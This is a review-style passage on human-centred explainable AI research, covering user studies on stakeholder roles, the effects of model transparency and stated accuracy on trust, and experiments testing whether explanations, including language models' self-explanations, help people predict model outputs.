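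*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) surveyed more than 250 social science publications and drew four main findings from them. One is that people who ask why something happened usually mean why it happened *instead of something else*. The refused loan applicant, for example, may be thinking of a neighbor who got a loan. If the neighbor had the same income and time in the job but no debt, the reason for her refusal is her debt. If the neighbor had the same debt and time in the job but earned £45,000 to her £30,000, the reason is her income. The bank's formula is the same in both cases, so a developer who doesn't know which neighbor she has in mind cannot tell which answer she needs.

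The other findings are that people select one or two causes from many, find causes more satisfying than statistics, and treat explanation as a kind of conversation in which the speaker takes into account what the listener already believes.

Most of this research is about how people explain everyday events and each other's behavior. Miller expected it to apply to machines too, partly because people attribute human traits to them. That is plausible, but researchers would have to test it on real systems. He presented the argument to designers as an invited speaker at the workshop *Interaction Design for Explainable AI* (2018).

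### Interpretable to whom?

The WHI paper by Tomsett and colleagues added that different people need different things from an explanation. They defined an explanation as information a system provides, and an interpretation as the understanding a person gains from it. If interpretability depends on that understanding, nobody can measure it by examining the model alone.

They also distinguished explanations of particular outputs from transparency, meaning information about a system's workings and training data. Their six roles need these in different combinations:

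| Role in the loan example | Needs explanations? | Needs transparency? |
|---|---|---|
| Creator (the lender or a developer) | Yes | Yes |
| Operator (customer-facing staff) | Yes | Only if it helps them use the system well |
| Executor (senior staff who set the policy) | Yes | Probably not |
| Decision-subject (the applicant) | Yes | Sometimes |
| Data-subject (earlier applicants) | No | Yes |
| Examiner (a regulator or ombudsman) | Yes | Yes |

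The earlier applicants, who are easy to overlook, never see the system's outputs but may want to know whether deleting their records would change the system. If it is a neural network, deletion has no effect until the lender retrains it. A model that compares each new applicant with stored ones would change immediately.

Tomsett and colleagues worked out the roles by discussing scenarios, without data from users, and called the result a first draft. In their medical scenario, they debated whether the doctor or the patient was making the decision. Later work in industry supported the general idea. Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020) found in *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* that what practitioners needed from interpretability depended on their role and on negotiation with colleagues.

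Others thought roles were too crude. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021) objected that roles lump together what people know and what they need. An auditor might want as much detail as a developer without having the same technical skill. A person's needs can also change while their role stays the same. For example, a doctor may want an overview of a system on the first day and the reasons for one patient's score a week later. Researchers therefore have to ask people what they need, even after identifying the audience.

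### Who was using explanations?

For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019), Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues interviewed about 50 people at about 30 organizations. Around 20 were data scientists who did not yet use explanation tools. The other 30 or so described how their organizations used explanations of individual predictions. They came from about 20 organizations, most of them members of the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that develops good practice for the industry.

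Engineers mostly used explanations to check their own models. Bhatt and colleagues listed eight deployments, five for machine-learning engineers and three for loan officers, insurance risk analysts and content moderators. None was for a loan applicant, a policyholder or someone whose post a moderator had removed. The listed criteria for comparing explanations were all mathematical, such as faithfulness.

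Organizations that wanted to show explanations to the public faced practical obstacles. One insurer wanted to tell drivers which past customers had most influenced their premiums. The calculation was too slow, and when it did finish, it often picked out highly unusual drivers who influenced everybody's premium. Elsewhere, explanations conflicted with experts' understanding of the subject or risked revealing private data.

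Explanations can still be useful to engineers. At one company, heatmaps showed engineers that a model meant to detect raised cheeks was relying on the mouth. The interview sample was far from random, and many interviewees were executives or researchers. Still, the interviews showed that the people who saw explanations differed from the people researchers often said needed them.

### Law and unreliable methods

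Data-protection law gave companies another reason to explain their models. As Bhatt and colleagues quote it, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. The quoted passage does not specify who must find the information meaningful, and it does not require companies to test it on anyone. Financial rules required firms to audit their models internally, which encouraged explanations for auditors. The law created a clearer demand for explanations than for user studies. *Policy alone is probably not the solution* (2025), a large-scale experiment, found that developers still struggled to design meaningful explanations for end users.

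By this time researchers also had doubts about the explanation methods themselves. LIME was unstable, and Rudin had objected to saliency maps. One organization working on credit models told Bhatt and colleagues that LIME's explanations were often unexpected and counterintuitive. That is weak evidence against LIME, since a model can itself be counterintuitive. Their criticism of gradients is stronger. A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change in the input, perhaps one that could never happen, so users may not learn anything they want to know from it.

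Researchers who doubt that explanations are useful have reason to test them on people. Jacovi and Goldberg's argument about faithfulness implies that an explanation's accuracy should instead be tested against the model.

### What do users ask?

In *Questioning the AI* (2020), Liao, Gruen and Miller tried to find out what users wanted to know. (This is Sarah Miller of IBM, not Tim Miller.) They interviewed 20 designers and user-experience specialists who worked on IBM's AI products. Before the interviews, they listed questions that existing methods could answer, such as why a model made a prediction and what would change it, and added others about the training data, the output and the model's performance. The participants first recalled what their users had asked, then went through the list.

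The interviews produced 170 user questions, and the prepared categories covered 124 of them. Another 22 were too specific to one product to be of general interest. The remaining 24 covered topics missing from the list, such as how a system changes over time and what its terms mean. The figure of 124 overstates what explanation algorithms can do, because a question about where the training data came from needs documentation, not an algorithm.

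Designers often ranked questions about individual predictions highest and questions about performance lowest. As Tim Miller's survey suggested, many users who asked "why" also wanted to know "why not". One designer working on a sales inventory tool complained that LIME might attribute poor expected sales to a boot cut without showing whether a skinny cut would do better. Users also wanted reasons they could act on. A supply-chain manager can do nothing about a delay caused by the weather, but might fix a smaller problem with a phone call.

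Liao and colleagues acknowledged that everything they had heard about users came from designers at one company. Their study is good evidence that designers found existing explanations inadequate, but its ranking of users' needs is second-hand.

### Explanation as a design problem

*Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (Liao, Pribić and colleagues, 2021) turned the questions into a design procedure. A product team collects its users' questions, chooses explanation techniques that can answer them, and judges the design by the same questions. The paper demonstrates the procedure on a healthcare tool that predicts adverse events.

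In *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)*, Liao and Varshney described explanation as a design problem as much as a technical one. After a bank has chosen a feature attribution or a counterfactual for a loan applicant, somebody has to decide how much detail to show, whether to use words or a chart, and whether to tell the applicant what counts as debt. The explanation succeeds if she understands enough to do what she wants to do. On this view, researchers should study users at the start of the work as well as at the end.

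In *Human-centered Explainable AI*, Ehsan and Riedl (2020) wanted designers to look beyond the individual user. Their sociotechnical approach treats the technology and the organization around it as one system. They imagined an engineer who receives an AI recommendation about how much computing capacity to buy. Too little could crash the company's services and too much would waste money, and the engineer has to answer to colleagues either way. A technical explanation based on past usage may not be enough, because the engineer may also want to know whether those colleagues agree.

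Ehsan and Riedl also questioned the common assumption that a good explanation makes people accept the AI's output. They suggested that designers might aim for reasonable skepticism in a hospital where a program decides the order in which radiologists see cases, because a wrong order could delay an emergency case. These scenarios were proposals for research, and the paper's experiments were about a video game.

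### Can an explanation help if it is wrong about the model?

The game experiments illustrate a serious objection to starting from what an audience wants. An explanation that misdescribes the model may fail the people it was designed for. Suppose the bank's explanation cites the applicant's debt, but the network rejected her for another reason. If she pays off the debt and is rejected again, she is worse off than if she had received no explanation.

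In the game *Frogger*, a frog has to cross a road and a river. Ehsan and Riedl trained a program to explain an AI player's moves in everyday language, using more than 2,000 explanations from 60 people. The AI player chose its moves using only the seven-by-seven grid of squares around the frog. One version of the program had the same view, while another could use the whole screen, including things the player had not taken into account. Participants generally preferred the more detailed explanations, which the second version was designed to produce.

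Ehsan and Riedl thought that such detail helped people form a stable picture of the player's behavior. But the picture could be wrong, and someone who believes that the player plans around a distant truck will be surprised when it doesn't. Ehsan and Riedl acknowledged that their method gave up an accurate view of the player's decision-making in return for speed.

Miller and colleagues reported that people often prefer a simple explanation to a more probable one, and do not judge explanations mainly by how likely they are to be true. Liao and Varshney describe an experiment with a nutrition recommender in which explanations with no useful content produced about as much trust as real ones.

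Liao and Varshney answer the objection by arguing that how accurate an explanation must be depends on what people need it for. Someone diagnosing a fault may need the exact chain of causes, while someone who only wants to predict the model's output may manage with an approximate rule. They add that developers have a duty to understand an explanation's limitations and tell people about them. This is a reasonable defense of approximations whose errors are known and small in the cases that matter to the user.

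They go further and suggest that explanations modeled on human ones, like those in *Frogger*, could help laypeople judge whether a model's predictions are valid. This is harder to accept, because a program trained to give human reasons for a move may give a sensible reason even when the AI player made the move for a bad one.

Human-centered explanations can avoid that risk. When the bank tells the applicant that her neighbor got the loan because he had no debt, the answer is short, selective and fitted to her question, and it also describes the formula accurately. The objection is a good reason not to judge explanations by users' approval alone, but testing them on users is still useful because a perfectly faithful explanation can be too complicated to use.

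## Does showing people how a model works help them use it?

The usual case for an inherently interpretable model is that people who can read its decision rule will use it better. The bank's clerk should be able to predict the formula's scores, rely on them when they are sound and overrule them when they are not. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues tested all three expectations in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018; final version at CHI 2021), which reports four experiments with 3,800 participants. They preregistered the experiments, recording their hypotheses before collecting data. Seeing a short formula made people better at predicting the model's output. It did not consistently make them follow good predictions more closely, and in three of the four experiments it made them somewhat worse at correcting a bad one.

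### One model, four presentations

Participants estimated what apartments on New York's Upper West Side had sold for, with help from a linear model. The simpler version of the model was:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

An apartment with one bathroom and 925 square feet comes to $1,015,000, which participants saw rounded to $1.0 million. It had sold for $925,000.

The experiment had a two-by-two design. Some participants saw this two-input model, and others saw one with eight inputs, which added facts such as the number of bedrooms and the distance from the subway. Within each group, some saw the coefficients and others saw only the predicted price. A fifth group, the baseline, had no model. Everyone saw all eight facts about every apartment.

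Two models with different inputs would normally give different prices, so a difference between the groups might come from the models rather than their presentation. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues therefore used the same weights for bathrooms and area in the eight-input model as in the other, and chose apartments for which both models gave the same rounded price. With one exception, described below, every group that had a model saw the same predictions. Participants were assigned to groups at random, so any systematic difference in behavior had to come from the presentation.

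The first experiment had 1,250 participants, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They practiced on ten apartments, learning the real price after each. Then, for each of twelve new apartments, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and estimated the price themselves. The last two apartments were unusual, and the model made large errors on them.

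### Predicting and following the model

The table gives average results for the ten ordinary apartments.

| Group | Error in guessing the model's prediction | Distance of own estimate from the model's | Error in estimating the real price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two inputs, visible coefficients | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Eight inputs, visible coefficients | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
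| Two inputs, hidden coefficients | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Eight inputs, hidden coefficients | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
| No model | | | $331,000 |

Showing people the model's formula helped them guess its predictions only when the formula was short. The two-input formula cut their error by about a third, but the eight-input formula did not help, and the people who saw it guessed worst of all the groups.

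The model's predicted prices were wrong by about $165,000 on average, based on the published list of apartments, while participants who saw those predictions were wrong by at least $232,000. The model helped participants, but they would have done better still by copying its predictions, so there was no complementary performance.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues predicted that people would follow the visible two-input model more closely than the hidden eight-input one. They found no significant difference ($155,000 against $151,000). On average, the two groups that saw coefficients strayed about $12,000 further from the model than the two that did not. People who saw the short formula said they were more confident in the model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but they did not follow it more closely.

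A second experiment, with 750 new participants, divided the prices by ten in case New York prices had confused people. The main results were the same, except that the difference in confidence was no longer significant.

### Correcting a large mistake

A model that adds $350,000 for every bathroom will overprice a small apartment that has several. One of the two unusual apartments was real, with one bedroom, two bathrooms and 750 square feet. It had sold for $649,000, but the two-input model priced it at $1.19 million and the eight-input model at $1.10 million. It was the only apartment the two models priced differently. The researchers invented the other apartment, which had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. Both models priced it at $1.5 million.

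On the three-bathroom apartment, people who could see the coefficients stayed closer to the inflated price, although the researchers had expected them to be better at catching these errors. The effect was small. Whether the coefficients were visible explained just under 1% of the variation in how far participants departed from the model, and about 3% in the second experiment.

For the two-bathroom apartment, participants' estimates were not clearly closer to or further from the model's when they could see its coefficients, but their errors about the real price were larger. Distance from the model's estimate can miss this because it ignores direction. A person who raises the model's inflated estimate by $200,000 gets the same score as one who lowers it by $200,000. Participants without a model came closest to the real price, so the model made estimates worse for this apartment, although it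 helped with ordinary ones.

### Weight of advice

Distance from the model also fails to show whether somebody took its advice or agreed with it all along. For the third experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used a measure from research on advice-taking called weight of advice:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{|u_2 - u_1|}{|m - u_1|}$$

Here $u_1$ is the person's first estimate, $m$ is the model's prediction and $u_2$ is the person's final estimate. Suppose the model predicts $1.2 million. One participant starts at $800,000 and ends at $1.1 million, so the weight of advice is 300,000 ÷ 400,000 = 0.75. Another starts at $1.1 million and stays there, for a weight of zero. Both finish $100,000 from the prediction, but only the first moved toward it. A weight of 1 means adopting the model's price, and 0.5 means moving halfway to it. The measure is undefined when the first estimate equals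 the prediction, so the researchers left those cases out.

The 999 participants gave first estimates for all twelve apartments before they saw any model. The researchers chose this order because, in a pilot study, people who had seen the two-input formula gave first estimates for later apartments that were already close to the model's. They had apparently learned the formula. Such learning may be a benefit of simple visible models, but it would have distorted the measurement.

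The average weight of advice was 0.64 for both visible models, 0.55 for the hidden two-input model and 0.60 for the hidden eight-input model. The preregistered comparison, 0.64 against 0.60, was not significant, and the paper's main text reports that people followed the visible model no more closely. However, the difference was significant (p = 0.001) in an appendix test that compared the two visible groups combined with the two hidden groups combined. Seeing the coefficients seems to have made people slightly more receptive to the model's advice here, whereas in the first experiment people who saw them strayed slightly more from its predictions. Neither effect was large, and together they do not support a general rule.

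Another group saw the predictions of the eight-input model with hidden workings under the label "Human Expert". Their weight of advice was 0.61, practically the same as when the predictions were labeled "Model".

In this experiment, visible coefficients did not make people worse at correcting the model's price for either unusual apartment.

### Pointing out the unusual apartment

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues thought two things might explain the change. One was information overload. People busy with coefficients might not notice an odd apartment, but in the third experiment they had already looked at every apartment before the coefficients appeared. The other was anchoring, the tendency to stay near a number already in view. In the first two experiments, participants made their final estimate with their guess of the model's prediction still on screen. People who could see the short formula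 guessed well, so when the model overpriced an apartment, they had a high number in front of them. People who could not see the formula tended to guess too low, apparently because they assumed the model would allow for the strange layout.

The fourth experiment, with 800 participants, used only the two-input model and dropped the guessing step, which removed the anchor. It included two invented apartments with an odd combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, the earlier one and an even smaller one. For these apartments, half of the participants saw a message that pointed out the odd combination and asked them to take it into account.

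| Average estimate | One bedroom, three bathrooms, 726 sq ft | One bedroom, three bathrooms, 350 sq ft |
|---|---|---|
| Model's prediction (rounded) | $1.5 million | $1.1 million |
| Visible coefficients, no message | $1.43 million | $1.03 million |
| Hidden coefficients, no message | $1.32 million | $0.92 million |
| Visible coefficients, message | $1.27 million | $0.89 million |
| Hidden coefficients, message | $1.27 million | $0.84 million |

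Without the message, people who saw the coefficients again made corrections that were about $110,000 smaller on each apartment, so the anchor cannot be the whole explanation. With the message, the gap disappeared on the larger apartment, and on the smaller one it shrank to $50,000, which was not statistically significant.

This fits the overload account but does not establish it. People who see a formula might instead think its output is better justified, and a message naming the exact problem could correct that too. The researchers did not record where participants looked or ask them to think aloud, so they could not distinguish these explanations. The preregistered tests also checked for the gap separately with and without the message, but did not directly test whether the message narrowed it.

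### Experts and neural networks

Showing laypeople a linear model's formula is useful if the formula is short and they need to predict the model's output. It is unlikely to improve their estimates or help them catch errors, and a warning about unusual cases may help more. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also suggested asking people for their own estimate first and hiding the coefficients until someone asks for them.

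Transparency may still help experts. An estate agent would probably notice without a warning that three bathrooms is unusual for 726 square feet, and a statistician might see at once that $350,000 per bathroom cannot be right for every apartment. The researchers themselves read the coefficients to work out which apartments the model would price wrongly, and noted that this would have been harder with a black box.

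The results are also a poor guide to explaining neural networks. Participants with visible coefficients saw a complete and exact decision rule, and a neural network has none that a layperson could read. Its users would instead get a post hoc explanation, which might be unfaithful, and researchers have had to test separately whether such explanations help people predict a model's output. Participants with hidden coefficients, however, may have behaved much as they would with a neural network, because they had no reason to think the model was linear.

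### Which kinds of complexity slow people down?

The eight-input formula was longer than the two-input one, but length is only one kind of complexity. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, compared several kinds of complexity in sets of if-then rules. Participants used the rules to choose meals or medicines for imaginary aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. They had to work out the system's recommendation, check a recommendation they were given, or say whether changing one fact would change the answer.

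One kind of complexity was the number of new concepts. A bank could define "stretched" as "debt over £8,000 and income under £35,000", and then use the word "stretched" in its lending rules. This makes the rules shorter, but readers have to remember what "stretched" means.

| Addition to the rule set | Extra time per question |
|---|---|
| One more line | 1.0 to 1.2 seconds |
| One more term in each rule's output | 1.6 to 2.4 seconds |
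| One more new concept | About 6 seconds |
| One more repetition of an input | 0.9 to 1.9 seconds, not significant |

New concepts had a clear effect for both meals and medicines, but length had a significant effect for only one of them, which was meals according to the paper's text and medicines according to its table of p-values. In an earlier paper from the same group, *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018) had likewise found that extra lines and new concepts slowed people down more than repeated inputs did.

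Naming a concept once, instead of spelling it out wherever it was needed, made people slower by about 8 seconds for meals and 13 for medicines. Lage and colleagues had expected it to save time. They suggested that separate definitions may make a rule set harder to scan. The bank's clerks might therefore work faster if every rule repeated the limits on debt and income.

These findings are about speed, since no kind of complexity significantly changed how often people were right, perhaps because the instructions put accuracy first. Only 367 of the 900 recruits passed the practice questions and the other checks, so the participants were a select group. They only had to apply the rules, whereas the apartment buyers also had to decide whether the model was wrong.

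### Telling people how accurate the model is

Vaughan and Wallach, who both worked on the apartment experiments, also studied a much simpler kind of information, namely how often a model is right. Their work with Ming Yin on this question was the only human experiment at WHI 2018. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) reported three experiments at CHI.

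In the first experiment, 1,994 people predicted whether speed daters would want to see their dates again. For each date, they made a prediction, saw the model's prediction, and could then change their own. Some heard nothing about the model's accuracy, while others heard that it was 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% on earlier data. The model made the same predictions for everyone. Halfway through, after 20 dates, everyone learned their own accuracy so far and the model's, which was always 80%.

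People who were told the model had high accuracy switched to its answer more often when they disagreed with it. Stated accuracy accounted for about 6% of the variation in switching before participants received feedback at the halfway point, and 1.4% afterward. A bonus of ten cents for each correct answer made no detectable difference.

The feedback also increased trust among people who had heard the model was 95% accurate and then learned it had scored only 80%. Yin and colleagues think people were comparing the model with themselves, since only 3.4% of participants had matched or beaten it. This came from an exploratory analysis. But in the second experiment, people who had heard 90% and then saw a score of 55% did not clearly increase their trust, even if their own score was lower.

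A single percentage thus influenced how much laypeople relied on a model, even though they learned nothing about how it worked. That influence is useful only if the percentage still holds for the cases they face and they know what to do with it. He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023), in *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, found that familiar analogies could make stated accuracy easier to understand, but that better understanding did not necessarily lead people to rely on the system more appropriately or perform better with it.

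## Can people predict a model better after seeing explanations?

The short apartment-price formula helped people guess the model's output. Other researchers have tested whether post hoc explanations also improve people's ability to predict a model's outputs (simulatability). In most of these experiments, explanations made little measurable difference. The largest gain came with an image model that had a simple fault, which was that it relied on the background instead of the animal. Language models' explanations of their own outputs often help other models predict them, but a recent experiment with people found almost no gain.

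### Two kinds of prediction test

In forward simulation, participants see a new input and predict the model's output. For example, they might read a loan application and predict whether a bank's model will reject it. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input with the model's output, and predict the output for an edited version of that input. For example, if the model rejected an applicant who owes £10,000, they might predict whether it would still reject her if she owed £4,000.

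Both tests can use the same measure:

gain = accuracy with explanations − accuracy without explanations

If participants correctly predict 12 of 20 model decisions without explanations and 14 of 20 with them, their accuracy rises from 60% to 70%, a gain of 10 percentage points.

Participants can also score well without understanding the model. A LIME explanation often comes with the model's predicted probability. If participants see this for the applicant whose result they have to predict, they can simply read the answer from the screen, such as a 92% probability of refusal. They can also ignore the model and guess the true answer. Hase and Bansal trained a network to predict whether people earn more than $50,000 a year, and it was right about 83% of the time, so anyone who knew the true answers could have predicted about 83% of its outputs without learning anything about it.

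### Predicting Vicki

An early experiment by Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018), in *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, used a model they called Vicki, which answers questions about photographs. Vicki had odd habits, such as answering from the first few words of a question, or giving the main color of the picture as the color of a small object in it. Some participants predicted whether Vicki would answer correctly, while others predicted which of 1,000 possible answers it would give. Each of the 280 participants saw one question, such as "What color is the umbrella?", with 100 images, 50 for practice and 50 for the test.

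Feedback during practice greatly improved people's predictions. People who learned Vicki's real answer after each guess predicted 51% of its exact answers in the test, compared with 21% for people without feedback. On the easier task, people without feedback scored 63%, only slightly above the 58% they would have scored by always guessing "correct". Feedback added 13 points.

Explanations made no significant difference on either task. The researchers tried a chart of Vicki's confidence in its top five answers (with the answers hidden), maps of the image regions and words it gave the most weight, and Grad-CAM, a kind of saliency map. In most conditions, people saw the explanation for the same image they were making a prediction about. This can give away answers, but that would have made the explanations seem more helpful, so it cannot explain the lack of improvement. People who saw explanations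 only during practice also did no better.

The confidence chart may have contained too little information. A rule based on Vicki's confidence in its top answer correctly predicted success or failure only 60% of the time. When the researchers tried the tasks themselves, they also noticed how easy it was to imagine patterns in the explanations.

### Five methods and 32 students

Hase and Bansal built four safeguards into their tests:

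- They kept explained inputs separate from test inputs, so that an explanation could not give away the answer.
- They compared explained examples with the same examples unexplained. (The practice-only group in the Vicki experiment had come close to this.)
- They chose inputs so that the model was right on half and wrong on half, which made guessing the truth useless.
- They made participants predict every case. Otherwise a method that helped with only a few easy cases could look good.

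The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics and received training for the test. Ten came back for a second test with a different method and dataset. After exclusions, the researchers had 39 tests and 2,166 responses. One dataset consisted of sentences from movie reviews, which a network classified as positive or negative, and the other was the income data.

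Each participant saw one of five kinds of explanation: LIME, prototypes, Anchor, Decision Boundary or Composite. Anchor finds a rule that makes the model's prediction very likely whenever the rule applies, such as "the review contains the word 'bittersweet'". Decision Boundary shows a series of small edits that ends with the model changing its answer. Composite combined the other four.

In the forward test, participants predicted the model's outputs for the same 16 or 32 new inputs before and after seeing explanations of the examples they had studied. In the counterfactual test, they saw inputs with the model's outputs and predicted its outputs for edited versions of those inputs. Half of the edits changed the output. Participants then repeated the task with explanations of the original inputs.

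The table gives the gains in percentage points, with the half-width of each 95% confidence interval. The first two columns of numbers combine both kinds of test, and the last two combine both datasets.

| Method | Movie reviews | Income data | Forward tests | Counterfactual tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.99 ± 9.58 | **11.25 ± 8.83** | 5.70 ± 9.05 | 5.25 ± 10.59 |
| Anchor | 1.71 ± 9.43 | 5.01 ± 8.58 | 0.86 ± 10.48 | 5.66 ± 7.91 |
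| Prototype | 3.68 ± 9.67 | 1.68 ± 10.07 | −2.64 ± 9.59 | **9.53 ± 8.55** |
| Decision Boundary | −1.93 ± 13.25 | 5.27 ± 10.08 | −0.92 ± 11.87 | 2.48 ± 11.62 |
| Composite | 3.80 ± 11.09 | 0.33 ± 10.30 | −2.07 ± 8.51 | 7.36 ± 9.38 |

Only the two results in bold are statistically significant. LIME raised people's accuracy on the income data by 11.25 points (interval about 2 to 20, p = 0.014), and prototypes raised their accuracy in counterfactual tests by 9.53 points (interval about 1 to 18, p = 0.032).

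### What can two results out of 20 support?

Two significant results among 20 are weak evidence. If no explanation had any effect and the 20 comparisons were independent, two or more would be significant by chance about a quarter of the time. That figure is only a rough guide, because every response counts twice, once by dataset and once by type of test, so the comparisons are not independent. A standard correction for 20 comparisons would require a p-value below 0.0025, and both results are well above that. LIME's result would fail even a correction for just the five methods tested on the income data, which requires a p-value below 0.01.

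The overlap also makes the two results harder to interpret. Hase and Bansal concluded that LIME improved both forward and counterfactual prediction on the income data, but the 11.25-point gain combines the two tests and could have come mostly from one of them. The prototype figure combines the two datasets, so that gain could also have come mostly from one. Across all responses, people who saw prototypes improved by only about 3 points, because they did slightly worse in the forward tests.

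Each figure also came from few people. The researchers collected at least three complete tests for each pairing of method and dataset, then assigned everyone else to Composite. The LIME result for the income data therefore probably comes from three or four students, few enough that one quick learner could shift the average a lot.

These results don't show that the explanations were useless, because most of the intervals include both zero and a gain of 10 points. Hase and Bansal also advised caution. LIME on tabular data was a good candidate for a larger experiment.

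Participants' ratings of the explanations could not replace testing their predictions. Participants rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for how well it showed why the system "thought what it did". On the income data, Composite got the second-highest average rating, 5.10, but barely improved participants' predictions. In the counterfactual tests, higher ratings did not reliably go with correct predictions.

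One case suggests why some explanations failed. The model classified a review that called a film "bittersweet" as positive, and participants had to predict its answer after several words were changed, including "bittersweet" to "teary". Anchor's explanation was that "bittersweet" made a positive answer likely. That may have been true, but participants could not infer from it how the model would answer without the word. The model switched to negative, and only 7 of 13 responses across all the methods were correct.

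### Image models: wolves, leaves and foxes

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021), Colin, Fel and colleagues criticized two features of Hase and Bansal's design. Every participant worked first without explanations and then with them, so practice could affect the comparison. Participants also saw the true labels, which could bias them and are not needed to learn what a model does.

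Colin and colleagues instead assigned each person to one condition and left out the true labels. They recruited 1,150 people online and analyzed results from the 723 who passed their checks, about 30 per condition. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the model's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new images without explanations. One group saw no maps, and a control group saw maps that a program made from the images without using the model.

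In the first of three tasks, a model told huskies from wolves partly by the background, such as snow or grass. In the second, a model distinguished two plant families by their leaves, which is hard for non-botanists. In the third, a model often confused kit foxes with red foxes, and participants had to predict its answers, including its mistakes. The table shows the average percentage of correct predictions over the three rounds. An asterisk marks methods that were significantly better than no map.

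| Map shown during study | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6 | 75.2 | 59.9 |
| Control, unrelated to the model | 58.6 | 76.7 | 56.1 |
| Plain gradients | 65.6 | 84.8* | 60.0 |
| Gradient × input | 65.7 | 79.6 | 56.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 71.1 | 83.4* | 58.7 |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0* | 85.0* | 55.6 |
| Occlusion | 74.9* | 82.6 | 55.4 |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5* | 82.6 | 53.7 |

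Grad-CAM raised people's accuracy by 21 points on the wolf task but had the lowest score of all on the fox task. It had also failed to help people predict Vicki. A researcher who tested it on only one of these tasks could have concluded that it helped a lot or not at all, depending on the task.

Colin and colleagues' explanation for the difference is close to Rudin's objection to saliency maps. Knowing which part of an image a model relies on is enough to predict its behavior if that part is the snow instead of the wolf. If the model relies on a fox's ears, a person still has to work out whether it responds to their shape, size or color. In support of this, maps helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked alike, but that correlation covers only three tasks, so the explanation is plausible but not well tested. Standard measures of faithfulness did not predict which maps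 would be useful, and some maps that scored well on them helped people least.

### Can people predict a language model from its own explanation?

A language model can explain itself in ordinary words, either by reasoning before it answers (a chain of thought) or by justifying the answer afterward. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) applied counterfactual simulation to both. If a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader would expect it to say that penguins can fly too. In one real case, GPT-4 said it would be hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people there do not commonly eat pork, but then said it would not be hard to find pork belly there.

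Chen and colleagues had models generate follow-up questions, and asked online workers to infer the original model's answers from its explanations. They measured precision, the share of these inferences that matched the model's answers. On yes-or-no questions about general knowledge, precision was 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81% to 84% for GPT-4. Chains of thought were no more precise than explanations written after the answer. As a check, the researchers had a model justify answers it had not chosen, and precision fell from 83% to 38%.

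Nobody made predictions without the explanations, so these figures don't measure improvement. They also leave out the roughly four in ten questions for which workers thought the explanation implied no answer. Hase and Bansal had made people predict every case to avoid this kind of selection. Chen and colleagues also found almost no correlation (0.012) between an explanation's precision and how plausible people found it, which may be their most useful result. Training a model to give explanations that people like may therefore not make the model easier to predict.

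More recently, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) did measure the gain. Its 28 volunteers saw GPT-4's answers to similar questions, first without the model's explanations and then with them. Their accuracy on follow-up questions rose from 61.4% to 63.4%. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

Hong and Roth's results for people don't support their description of the improvement as consistent. People made 100 predictions for each of seven kinds of follow-up question, and the change ranged from six more correct predictions to two fewer. The overall gain of two points could easily be chance. Some volunteers also abandoned a correct guess after reading a persuasive detail that had no bearing on the model's next answer. A greater concern is that people became much more confident in predictions that had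 hardly improved.

### Can other models predict it?

Most recent studies use language models instead of people as judges, which is cheaper but may give different results. Hong and Roth tested both. Explanations raised prediction accuracy by about 30 points for a weaker model judge and 15 for a stronger one, compared with two for the human volunteers. On the questions the volunteers answered, a model judge made the same yes-or-no prediction as they did only about 60% of the time. The model judges could apparently decline to predict, so part of their gain may have come from answering more often.

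Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ran a much larger test with five judges, 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions. Most of the questions came from real records, such as patients' symptoms or census data on income, and the two records in a pair differed in no more than two facts. Self-explanations helped the judges predict every model, by between 3.8 and 10.8 points. The researchers also divided each gain by the most that was possible:

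$$\text{normalized gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

If a judge's accuracy rises from 80% to 85%, for example, the explanations have removed a quarter of the judge's errors. Overall, explanations removed between 11% and 37% of errors.

Even so, between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five judges to the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, on the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

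Most of the benefit does not depend on a model's self-knowledge. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer, and the normalized gain fell by only 2 to 4 points, from 30% or more. They took this drop as evidence that a model's explanations draw on information about itself that other models lack, which may be right.

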